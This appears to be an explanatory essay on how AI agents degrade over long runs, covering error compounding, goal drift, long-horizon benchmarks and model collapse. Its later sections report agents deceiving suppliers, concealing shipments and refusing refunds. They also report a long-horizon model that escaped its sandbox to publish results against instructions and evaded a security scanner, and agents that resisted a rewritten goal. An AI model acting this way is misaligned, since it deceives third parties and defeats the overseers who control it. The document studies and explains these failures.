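The record counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. The error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards, partly because the longest gaps between a code and its repeat could occur only late in the run. When Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, the counter failed in all 20 runs. Addition and copying showed no clear change, so a single overall score would have hidden the difference between the tasks.

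In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own counter values to be ten too high. Without reminders, the model carried the error forward unchanged, as the scalar example does at a = 1, and the counter was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct value preceded every message, the counter recovered within two steps.

More recent models also do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that builds and runs 3D scenes. By 13 steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (running in the Claude Code scaffold) scored roughly a fifth as high as they did on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in a different scaffold, Codex CLI. The scaffold therefore seems to affect the decline, although the comparison doesn't identify which part is responsible.

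A drop like this could come from compounding alone. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose testing the same agent on each stage of a task separately, starting from a correct state, and multiplying the success rates to predict the result for the whole task. They then compare the prediction with what happens when the agent does everything in one run:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

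If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, Γ is 1.41, and something besides the compounding of separate failures is making the full run harder. The cause could be the length of the transcript, a lost goal or damage from an earlier repair. Finding the cause takes further experiments, such as clearing the transcript while leaving the code unchanged.

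Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, which gives coding agents a series of bugs in the same project. Average success per bug was 58.9% when the agents started each bug from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when they started from correct code. The difficulty of the bugs alone can't explain those 318 failures. Self-conditioning may not explain them either, because a faulty earlier change can break the code for any programmer who inherits it.

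### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers disagree about whether a failure on a long task is a failure of reasoning. The dispute concerns nested tasks, in which a goal contains smaller goals of the same kind. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Moving the n − 1 discs works the same way, and so on down to a single disc. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

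Shojaee and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models trained to reason only appear to think, because they eventually fail when puzzles get longer. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong, so they must know the plan and fail only in executing it.

The constant-error formula shows how execution errors could look like a collapse of reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 discs (255 moves), 36% with 10 discs (1,023 moves) and 1.7% with 12 discs (4,095 moves). The success rate drops sharply as discs are added, even though the chance of an error on each move stays the same.

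This makes the execution account possible but doesn't establish it. The running-total task has no nested goals, whereas a model solving the Tower of Hanoi might fail because it loses track of which smaller goal it is working on, rather than because it makes random slips. If the model is making random slips, its error rate per move should be the same with 8 discs as with 12, and the errors should be spread throughout the solution. If it is losing track of its goals, errors should cluster where one smaller goal ends and another begins. Starting the model from a correct position halfway through, as Peng and colleagues' method does, would also help show whether the later moves are harder in themselves.

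The model's method also matters. The puzzle can be solved without nested goals by moving the smallest disc on every other move, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move of another disc in between. A model following this rule needs to know only the current position and whether to move the smallest disc next, so a failure with many discs would be weak evidence about its ability to handle nested goals. A model that can run code could instead write a short program to print the moves, so it would have to plan the solution but not work through thousands of separate steps itself.

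### Must long reasoning decay?

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, makes a much more general claim: under certain conditions, a single uninterrupted chain of reasoning loses its connection to the right answer exponentially fast. The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers. It uses a quantity called the decision advantage, ρ, which measures how well an ideal observer could work out the right answer from the model's current state. It is 1 if the observer would always be right and 0 if the observer could only guess. After L steps,

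ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀e^(−γL),

where ρ₀ is the initial advantage and γ is the rate of decay. If reliable reasoning needs an advantage of at least τ, the chain can't usefully be longer than

L* = (1/γ) ln(ρ₀/τ).

For example, with γ = 0.01, an initial advantage of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, the limit is about 220 steps.

Liao starts with four premises. The state has finite capacity, so it can't preserve an arbitrarily long history. Each step adds some randomness. The model follows a single path, with no branching, resets or backtracking. Finally, no outside signal is strong enough to remove the accumulated uncertainty.

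These premises are plausible for a model reasoning alone, but they don't imply exponential decay without a further premise, contraction. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Liao assumes that every step shrinks this distance, for any two distributions over states, to at most η times its previous value, for some fixed η below 1. The proof applies this to the distribution over states when one answer is right and the distribution when the other is. After L steps, the distance between them is at most ηᴸ times its starting value. If both answers were equally likely at the start, this distance equals the decision advantage, so γ = −ln η.

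The theorem therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion. Liao acknowledges that the paper doesn't derive contraction, calls it an "idealized abstraction" and leaves deriving it from a particular architecture to future work.

The premise is doubtful for transformers. If the state includes the text in the context window, each step adds a token and leaves the earlier text unchanged. Two different texts are still different after each gains a token, so the distance between them can't shrink until text starts to fall out of the window. Contraction is more plausible for a state-space model, whose hidden state has a fixed size, or for the part of a long context that a transformer actually uses. Serval's altered counter also fits the premise poorly, because the correct and incorrect values stayed ten apart, whereas contraction would have brought the two runs together.

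Even where contraction holds, the theorem does not apply to much of what agents do. It does not cover steps that bring in new information about the right answer, such as looking up an order or testing code. Backtracking violates its premise that the model follows a single path. Liao also places tools and external memory outside the study's scope.

Liao's advice to divide long reasoning into shorter segments may still be sound. In a text-based navigation game, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o explored more and went back and forth less when the scaffold periodically reset the run and removed repeated moves. This is evidence that resets can break a loop, but not that the advantage decays exponentially. A reset also doesn't help if the summary carried over contains the mistake.

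### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Length may affect the kind of error a model makes as well as the number. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail in the same way each time, as they would if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or differently from one run to the next. They divide a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, with both added up over all questions.

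The simplest example is a refund decision with one right answer, scored 1 if the agent gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent is right in a share q of runs, its mean squared error is 1 − q, made up of (1 − q)² squared bias and q(1 − q) variance. The error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, is therefore q. An agent that is right 90% of the time across many such decisions has an error-incoherence of 0 if it always fails on the same ones and 0.9 if it fails at random.

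For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Bias is the divergence between the right answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average divergence of individual predictions from that average. They collected at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, which were current in summer 2025. The tests included science questions, software repair tasks and questionnaires about AI risk.

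Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Difficulty might account for the whole pattern, because models reason for longer on harder questions. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each science question at the median reasoning length, and the samples for each software repair at the median number of actions. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with more reasoning or actions.

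Critics point out that this doesn't fully remove the problem. Some questions may allow only one answer in a short argument but several in a long one. The questions would then make longer samples vary more, whichever model produced them. The best reply is that even if length doesn't cause the variation, an unusually long run is still a useful warning that another attempt might end differently.

The paper's results favour this more modest reading. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets models think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused inconsistency, error-incoherence should have risen. More likely, a model that runs into difficulty both reasons for longer and becomes less consistent.

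Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the mix of errors didn't change uniformly. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

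Another objection concerns the word "incoherence", which suggests a confused system that can't pursue a goal. A model that almost never fails scores as highly incoherent if its failures are random, and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. A good poker player who deliberately varies their play could also score as incoherent. Hägele and colleagues now specify that they mean the incoherence of errors, and that the measure describes what failures look like, not how often they happen or how consistent successful runs are.

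That answers the complaint about terminology but limits what the results imply. The researchers take the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a model pursuing an unintended goal. But the tests had clear right answers, and the researchers don't think the models' training objectives were badly specified for these tasks. The experiments therefore offer little evidence about a model that has learned a wrong goal, and none about goal drift over days of work.

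Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E and left the bias unchanged. Averaging ten answers therefore removes 81% of the total error if variance accounts for 90% of it, but only 9% if bias does. The attempts must also start from the same point, so the refund agent can compare ten draft decisions but can't repeat a payment ten times and average the results.

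### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR's 2025 analysis found that leading models nearly always succeeded on tasks that take people less than about four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

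These figures are roughly what a constant hazard rate would produce. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 95% of four-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Comparing two horizons of the same model is a stricter test. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, the ratio between them is always the same:

H₈₀/H₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, from which the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. That is more than three times the measured value of 27 minutes, which was only 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

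Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce this gap even if the hazard were constant within every task. METR derives both horizons from a curve fitted to many different tasks. Suppose the model's 50% horizon is 25 minutes on 35% of these tasks and 12.7 hours on the other 65%. At 27 minutes, METR's 80% horizon, the model would succeed on 47% of the first group and 98% of the second, or 80% overall. At 289 minutes, METR's 50% horizon, it would fail on almost all of the first group and succeed on 77% of the second, or 50% overall.

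Many other mixtures would fit those two values equally well, so the match isn't evidence for this one. A hazard rate that actually falls during a task would also lower the ratio, and by Zhao's proof the curve of success against task length isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Human time is also an imperfect substitute for the number of steps a model takes, since a four-hour task for a person may not take a model four times as many steps as a one-hour task.

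METR's more recent figures are much higher. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. It puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months since 2019. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

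METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. Its 80% horizon may still lie within the range of the tasks, but the ratio between the two horizons becomes uncertain for the strongest models, and so does this test of the constant-hazard model.

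## Agents that run for days with a memory and a standing goal

A time horizon describes the length of task an agent can finish, but the refund agent's goal is to keep settling claims according to the shop's policy for as long as the shop runs it. Over weeks, an agent could handle each case competently and still end up applying a different policy from the one it started with.

### What changes while the weights stay fixed

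The network's weights don't change during a run, so apart from chance variation, any change in behaviour must come from its input. At the start, that input is mostly the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold places at the top of the context. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the first customer's message has 200, the prompt makes up 83% of the context. By the time the context holds 100,000 tokens, the prompt makes up 1%, and much of the rest is a record of the agent's own actions.

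Eventually the context window fills up, and the scaffold has to drop the oldest messages or have the model write a summary and continue from that. Later summaries condense earlier ones, so losses accumulate. Suppose a run produces 60 million tokens and the scaffold summarises after every 200,000, which makes 300 summaries. If each summary independently has a 99% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has a 5% chance of surviving to the end. At 99.9% per summary, the chance is 74%. The system prompt isn't lost this way if the scaffold copies it word for word into every new context, but an exception that a manager agreed to in the fortieth message can still be lost.

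Notes in an external file don't lose detail in this way, because the file doesn't change until someone edits it, but they can go out of date. *Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) gives the example of a stored instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. The approval may still be current, or a later decision may have replaced it. If the note has no date or source, the agent reads the same words in both cases, so it must act the same way in both and will be wrong in one. This argument assumes that the agent can't check the approval again, as a careful clerk would.

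An agent that resumes after an interruption needs a record of the actions it has completed, or it may pay the same refund twice. A goal can also expire while its record remains in the file. Shen adds that if a company replaces the model, the new one may give the same stored notes more or less weight. The paper proposes a design but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen.

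### Scoring a departure from the goal

Goal drift occurs when an agent's actions gradually depart from its assigned goal. It is hard to measure because most goals allow many different actions. A refund agent that rejects more claims in its third week may have drifted, or it may have received weaker claims. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) avoids this ambiguity by using two goals that require opposite actions.

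Their agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its goal, set in the system prompt, is either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The researchers sorted the stocks into two groups, one for each goal, so buying for one goal works against the other. Each time step is a quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and trades through its tools.

In one setting, the agent spends 30 quarters under pressure from news of more successful rivals, emails from unhappy investors and distracting technical questions, but nobody directly tells it to change its goal. Once it has started to drift, it also reads favourable news about its new strategy. In another setting, the system prompt tells the agent to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then switch back. The temporary phase lasts between 2 and 64 quarters, or about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens, and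 the ten quarters after it count towards the score. A third setting combines the switch with pressure.

Drift through action compares two runs:

GD_actions = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that serve its goal. The subscript b stands for a baseline run without pressure or a switch, and e for the run under evaluation. If the agent invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Subtracting the baseline means that an agent doesn't score as drifting merely because it is always a poor investor.

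Drift through inaction measures a failure to undo earlier work:

GD_inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b,

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that serve the temporary goal. If 30% of the portfolio remains in those stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline, the score is 0.25. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and negative values count as zero.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs per condition. When the system prompt simply gave profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted furthest under pressure, with scores above 0.9. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With emissions as the goal, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent it had only one goal and should ignore the other, removed most of the drift.

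Switching back to the original goal was harder, even with the forceful prompt. Across models and conditions, scores for drift through inaction were higher than scores for drift through action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for action in all 240 of its runs, but after 64 quarters on the temporary goal, with pressure added, it failed to sell many of its old stocks and scored 0.72 for inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, without any pressure. A refund agent might similarly apply a new policy to new claims but leave older claims on hold under the old policy.

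### Why the agents drifted

The agents drifted even though the system prompt remained in their context throughout these runs. One possible cause is the distance between the prompt and the latest decision. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance alone can't explain the drift in the original runs.

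A follow-up experiment kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be most affected. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as self-conditioned models repeat their own errors. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant and copying gibberish is a different failure from pursuing the wrong goal.

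A more direct test emptied the context at the end of the temporary phase but kept the system prompt and portfolio, so the agent had the same holdings without the record of how it had acquired them. Drift no longer rose with the length of the temporary phase. In this environment at least, the history in the context seems to have caused the drift, rather than the growing complexity of the portfolio.

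### Drift inherited from another agent

Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well, Arike and colleagues advise against using their environment to compare future frontier models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that the environment could still expose weaknesses in later models when they inherited another agent's history. They replaced the cumulative score with one that depends only on the current portfolio:

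GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total.

When all the money is invested, this measure is the share held in the wrong stocks. It returns to zero if an agent drifts and then fully corrects itself, whereas the cumulative score would still include the agent's early mistakes.

Under 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, showed little or no drift. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned on, usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

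When the inherited run included a 32-quarter temporary goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Agents' stated goals broadly matched their behaviour in the 2025 study, but these newer agents could identify the right goal and still fail to pursue it, which limits the value of asking an agent what its goal is.

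Menon and colleagues also tested whether an agent would accept a new goal. After 15 quarters of pursuing profit, they rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions, without announcing the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. An agent's history can therefore prevent a legitimate correction as well as cause drift. For the refund agent, editing the policy at the top of the context may not be enough if the context also contains hundreds of decisions made under the old policy.

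These results depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while patient deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered much better from an inherited history in this task than in managing a portfolio, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler. The score measures obedience to the system prompt rather than good judgement, so it counts treating the sickest first as drift, although many people would consider that the better policy.

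Models' existing values seem to influence which way they drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily abandoned instructions that worked against security or privacy but resisted pressure to abandon either value. Violations tended to increase over time, particularly under pressure. A rule that conflicts with a model's training may therefore need closer monitoring than one that agrees with it.

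Even the newest models in *Inherited Goal Drift* date from 2025, so its results can't establish how well models released in 2026 resist drift.

### Drift that levels off, and a simulation in which it accelerates

Drift need not grow without limit over a long run. The same issue arises with persona drift, in which a chatbot gradually abandons an assigned character or manner of speaking. *Drift No More?* (Dongre et al., 2025) describes drift in conversations of many turns in terms of equilibria. The scalar example shows how an equilibrium could arise, if the state is the amount of drift, a is the share that carries over to the next turn, and each turn adds 0.02. With a = 0.9, drift rises towards a fixed point of 0.2. If regular reminders of the instructions reduced a to 0.8, drift would settle at 0.1. But if the agent's record of its own behaviour pushed a up to 1, drift would keep growing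 until it reached the maximum of the scale. Drift that levels off at 0.2 is still a failure if the stated bound is 0.1.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which drift accelerates. It reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. This figure comes from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents. The simulation used rules to imitate the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its parameters supplied the correct answers.

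Rath measures drift with an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures such as which tools the agent chooses, how similar its answers are and how often humans intervene. The index compares each agent's later behaviour with its first 20 interactions, and a score below 0.85 out of 1 counts as detectable drift. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Because the first 20 interactions define normal behaviour, some parts of the index would also fall if an agent found a better way to work.

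A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions, but it can't show that they describe real agents. The paper's very small p-values come from comparing simulated systems with each other, so they can't show this either. The median of 73 is therefore no basis for deciding when to reset a real refund agent.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench also uses a simulated world, but real models make the decisions in it. In the original version, an agent ran a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each run lasted more than 20 million tokens. Petersson (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or had meltdowns, in which they stopped acting purposefully and started looping, contradicting themselves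 or inventing results. They rarely recovered from these meltdowns.

The failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up. Petersson takes this as a sign that memory limits didn't cause them. It seems reasonable to rule out the window's size on this evidence, but an agent can also fail to use information still in its context, as the goal-drift experiments show.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, is harder. It gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. An agent goes bankrupt if it can't pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders than in the earlier version. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model produces 60 to 100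 million tokens on average.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three new models on 24 September. With those results included, the leading average balances, to the nearest $100, were:

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
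| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The best agents now seem able to stay coherent for the whole year. Andon Labs reports that the top models tend to use their tools at a consistent rate throughout, with no sign of declining performance. They are also good at finding low prices. The balance depends on this skill too, so it is an imperfect measure of stability. An agent could behave consistently all year and earn little because it negotiates badly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that, but this doesn't mean that the agent became incoherent.

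Agents that performed steadily could still misbehave repeatedly. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds, concealed duplicate shipments and recorded the concealment in its notes as a policy. Because an agent rereads its notes, a single bad decision recorded there can become a standing rule.

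The system prompt tells the agents that only their final bank balance counts, so cheating suppliers serves their goal and isn't goal drift. The agents would probably score as perfectly faithful on a measure like the one in the trading experiments. A refund agent therefore needs separate measures of whether it pursues its goal and whether it respects the limits on how it may do so.

### A forgotten policy in a real shop

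Andon Labs also runs a real shop in San Francisco with an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened in April and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna took no decisive action until the lab told it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. It then recommended dismissing the employee, and the lab's staff reviewed and carried out the decision.

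This is a single case, reported second-hand, but it illustrates a failure that good notes can't prevent. The policy existed, and Luna could use it once someone told it to look. But an agent that has forgotten a policy has little reason to search for it, so something else has to prompt the search, such as a member of staff or a scheduled reminder. News Anyway also describes a July incident in which another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded no issue.

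### OpenAI's long-running model

Persistent agents can fail in more serious ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access.

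Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a barrier in their sandbox, the restricted environment that separates an agent from outside systems. The new model often looked for a way around such barriers. In one test, its user told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to a public code repository. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its results to the repository instead. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

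The older safeguards missed this for two reasons. They judged actions one at a time, but the model's individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence did not. The tests were also better suited to models that gave up sooner. This model needed an hour to get out of its sandbox, so a half-hour test of the benchmark task would have ended before it escaped.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them. It added tests based on the observed incidents, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session. When the company replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

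Access resumed, and OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the company gives no detection rates and tested the safeguards on the kinds of incident that had inspired them. OpenAI also acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

### Summaries, notes, resets and checks

Few experiments compare these designs directly. Resets have some of the best support, because emptying the context in the trading environment stopped drift from rising with the length of the temporary phase. The conditions were favourable, though, because the system prompt contained the goal and the agent could still look up its portfolio with its tools. A refund agent would need reliable records of its policy, open cases and past payments before its scaffold could safely clear the conversation.

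Replacing the model is not an adequate substitute for clearing the history. Takeover experiments by Menon and colleagues show that a model that resists drift in its own run can adopt it when it takes over another agent's run. A summary could also pass on drift if it describes the earlier decisions as normal practice. Rath's simulation provides the only figure for summarising in this literature, a 52% reduction in drift. In the same simulation, drift fell by 63% when work was sent to more stable agents and drifting agents were reset, and by 70% when agents were shown examples of their early behaviour. The ranking of the three methods might not hold for real systems.

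Restating the goal helps in some conditions. The forceful prompt in the 2025 trading study worked well against pressure but much less well when the agent had to reverse its earlier behaviour. Precise wording may matter as much as forceful wording. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. For the refund agent, "apply the new policy to all open claims, including those on hold" would be safer than "apply the new policy".

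The value of external notes is harder to isolate, because Vending-Bench 2 improved on the original's note-taking but also introduced new suppliers, new scoring and clearer instructions. Shen's proposal to store a source, date and period of validity with each belief would at least give an agent a reason to distrust an old note. But it would not have stopped Grok 4.7 from following its policy of concealment, because that policy was recent and came from the agent itself.

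That kind of failure calls for a check that does not rely on the agent's own memory. News Anyway describes a guardrail in Andon Labs' shop that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt and alerts the lab to violations. But this guardrail covers only the rules in the prompt, so it would miss violations of the attendance policy that Luna set itself. The refund agent's monitor would therefore need the payment records and a list of rules that staff keep up to date, to judge what the agent did without relying on the agent's notes.

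## Systems that learn from their own output or rewrite themselves

Two further loops change the system itself. In one, developers train a new model on data that earlier models generated. Each round can take months, and the main danger is that rare cases disappear from the data. In the other, an agent edits its own prompts, memory, tools or code and keeps running with the changes. A round can take minutes, and the main danger is that the agent loses a property nobody is testing.

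### Fitting a distribution to its own samples

The simplest version of the first loop uses a normal distribution. Draw 100 samples from one, estimate its mean and variance, draw 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean:

v = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so on average this estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With n = 100, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, as in the scalar example with a = 0.99 and no input. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of its original value (0.99¹⁰⁰).

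Most runs lose more than that, because a few runs in which the variance happens to stay high pull up the average. The median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so the expected variance never falls. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still tends to zero in individual runs. This happens because random percentage changes don't cancel out. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to n, so models trained on large datasets collapse slowly.

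Rare words disappear in a similar way. Suppose a model learns only how often each word occurs, then writes a new corpus of the same length. A word that occurred once has a 37% chance of being absent from the new corpus, and a model retrained on that corpus can then never produce it. Suresh and colleagues show that a word with λ occurrences in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k rounds. For 100 rounds, the minimum is 63% for a word that occurred 100 times and 1% for a word that occurred once. If the shop retrained its refund model every month only on last month's replies, unusual claims, such as a gift returned without a receipt, would probably vanish first.

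Fresh data can prevent this. If 10 of the 100 samples in each round come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its true value. The real samples give the loop a fixed point above zero, as the input x does in the scalar example.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls this kind of degradation "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses the improbable events in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

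In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, then had it generate a dataset of the same size to train the next generation. The first fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 34 on real text (lower is better). When no original data was kept, perplexity in later generations was 20 to 28 points higher. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. However, these models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference.

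The models generated text with beam search, which may also have sped up the collapse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it tends to leave out improbable ones.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually keep their old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. Error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. When the output replaced the old data, sampling at a lower temperature, which favours probable words, made error rise faster.

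For linear regression, they could calculate the effect exactly. When synthetic data replace the old data, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is n times the first model's error. When data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set. Its noise therefore contributes 1/i² as much squared error, and the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² ≤ π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

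The table gives the error relative to the first model. For comparison, the last column gives the error if all the added data were real.

| Rounds | Synthetic data replace old data | Replacement, with a growing dataset | Synthetic data accumulate | Real data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

Accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic data don't improve the model. A developer who collected real data instead would have a far better model after 100 rounds.

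The result also depends on the type of model. In variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, error still rose slowly when data accumulated. The generated faces kept broad features but lost details such as glasses.

### What is still in dispute

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites opposing findings that collapse persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, or that accumulation only delays it. The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the term, finds that its definitions conflict, sometimes within a single paper. In the table, the error under accumulation is bounded, so there is no collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition. Someone who expected more data to produce a better model could reasonably call the same result a failure.

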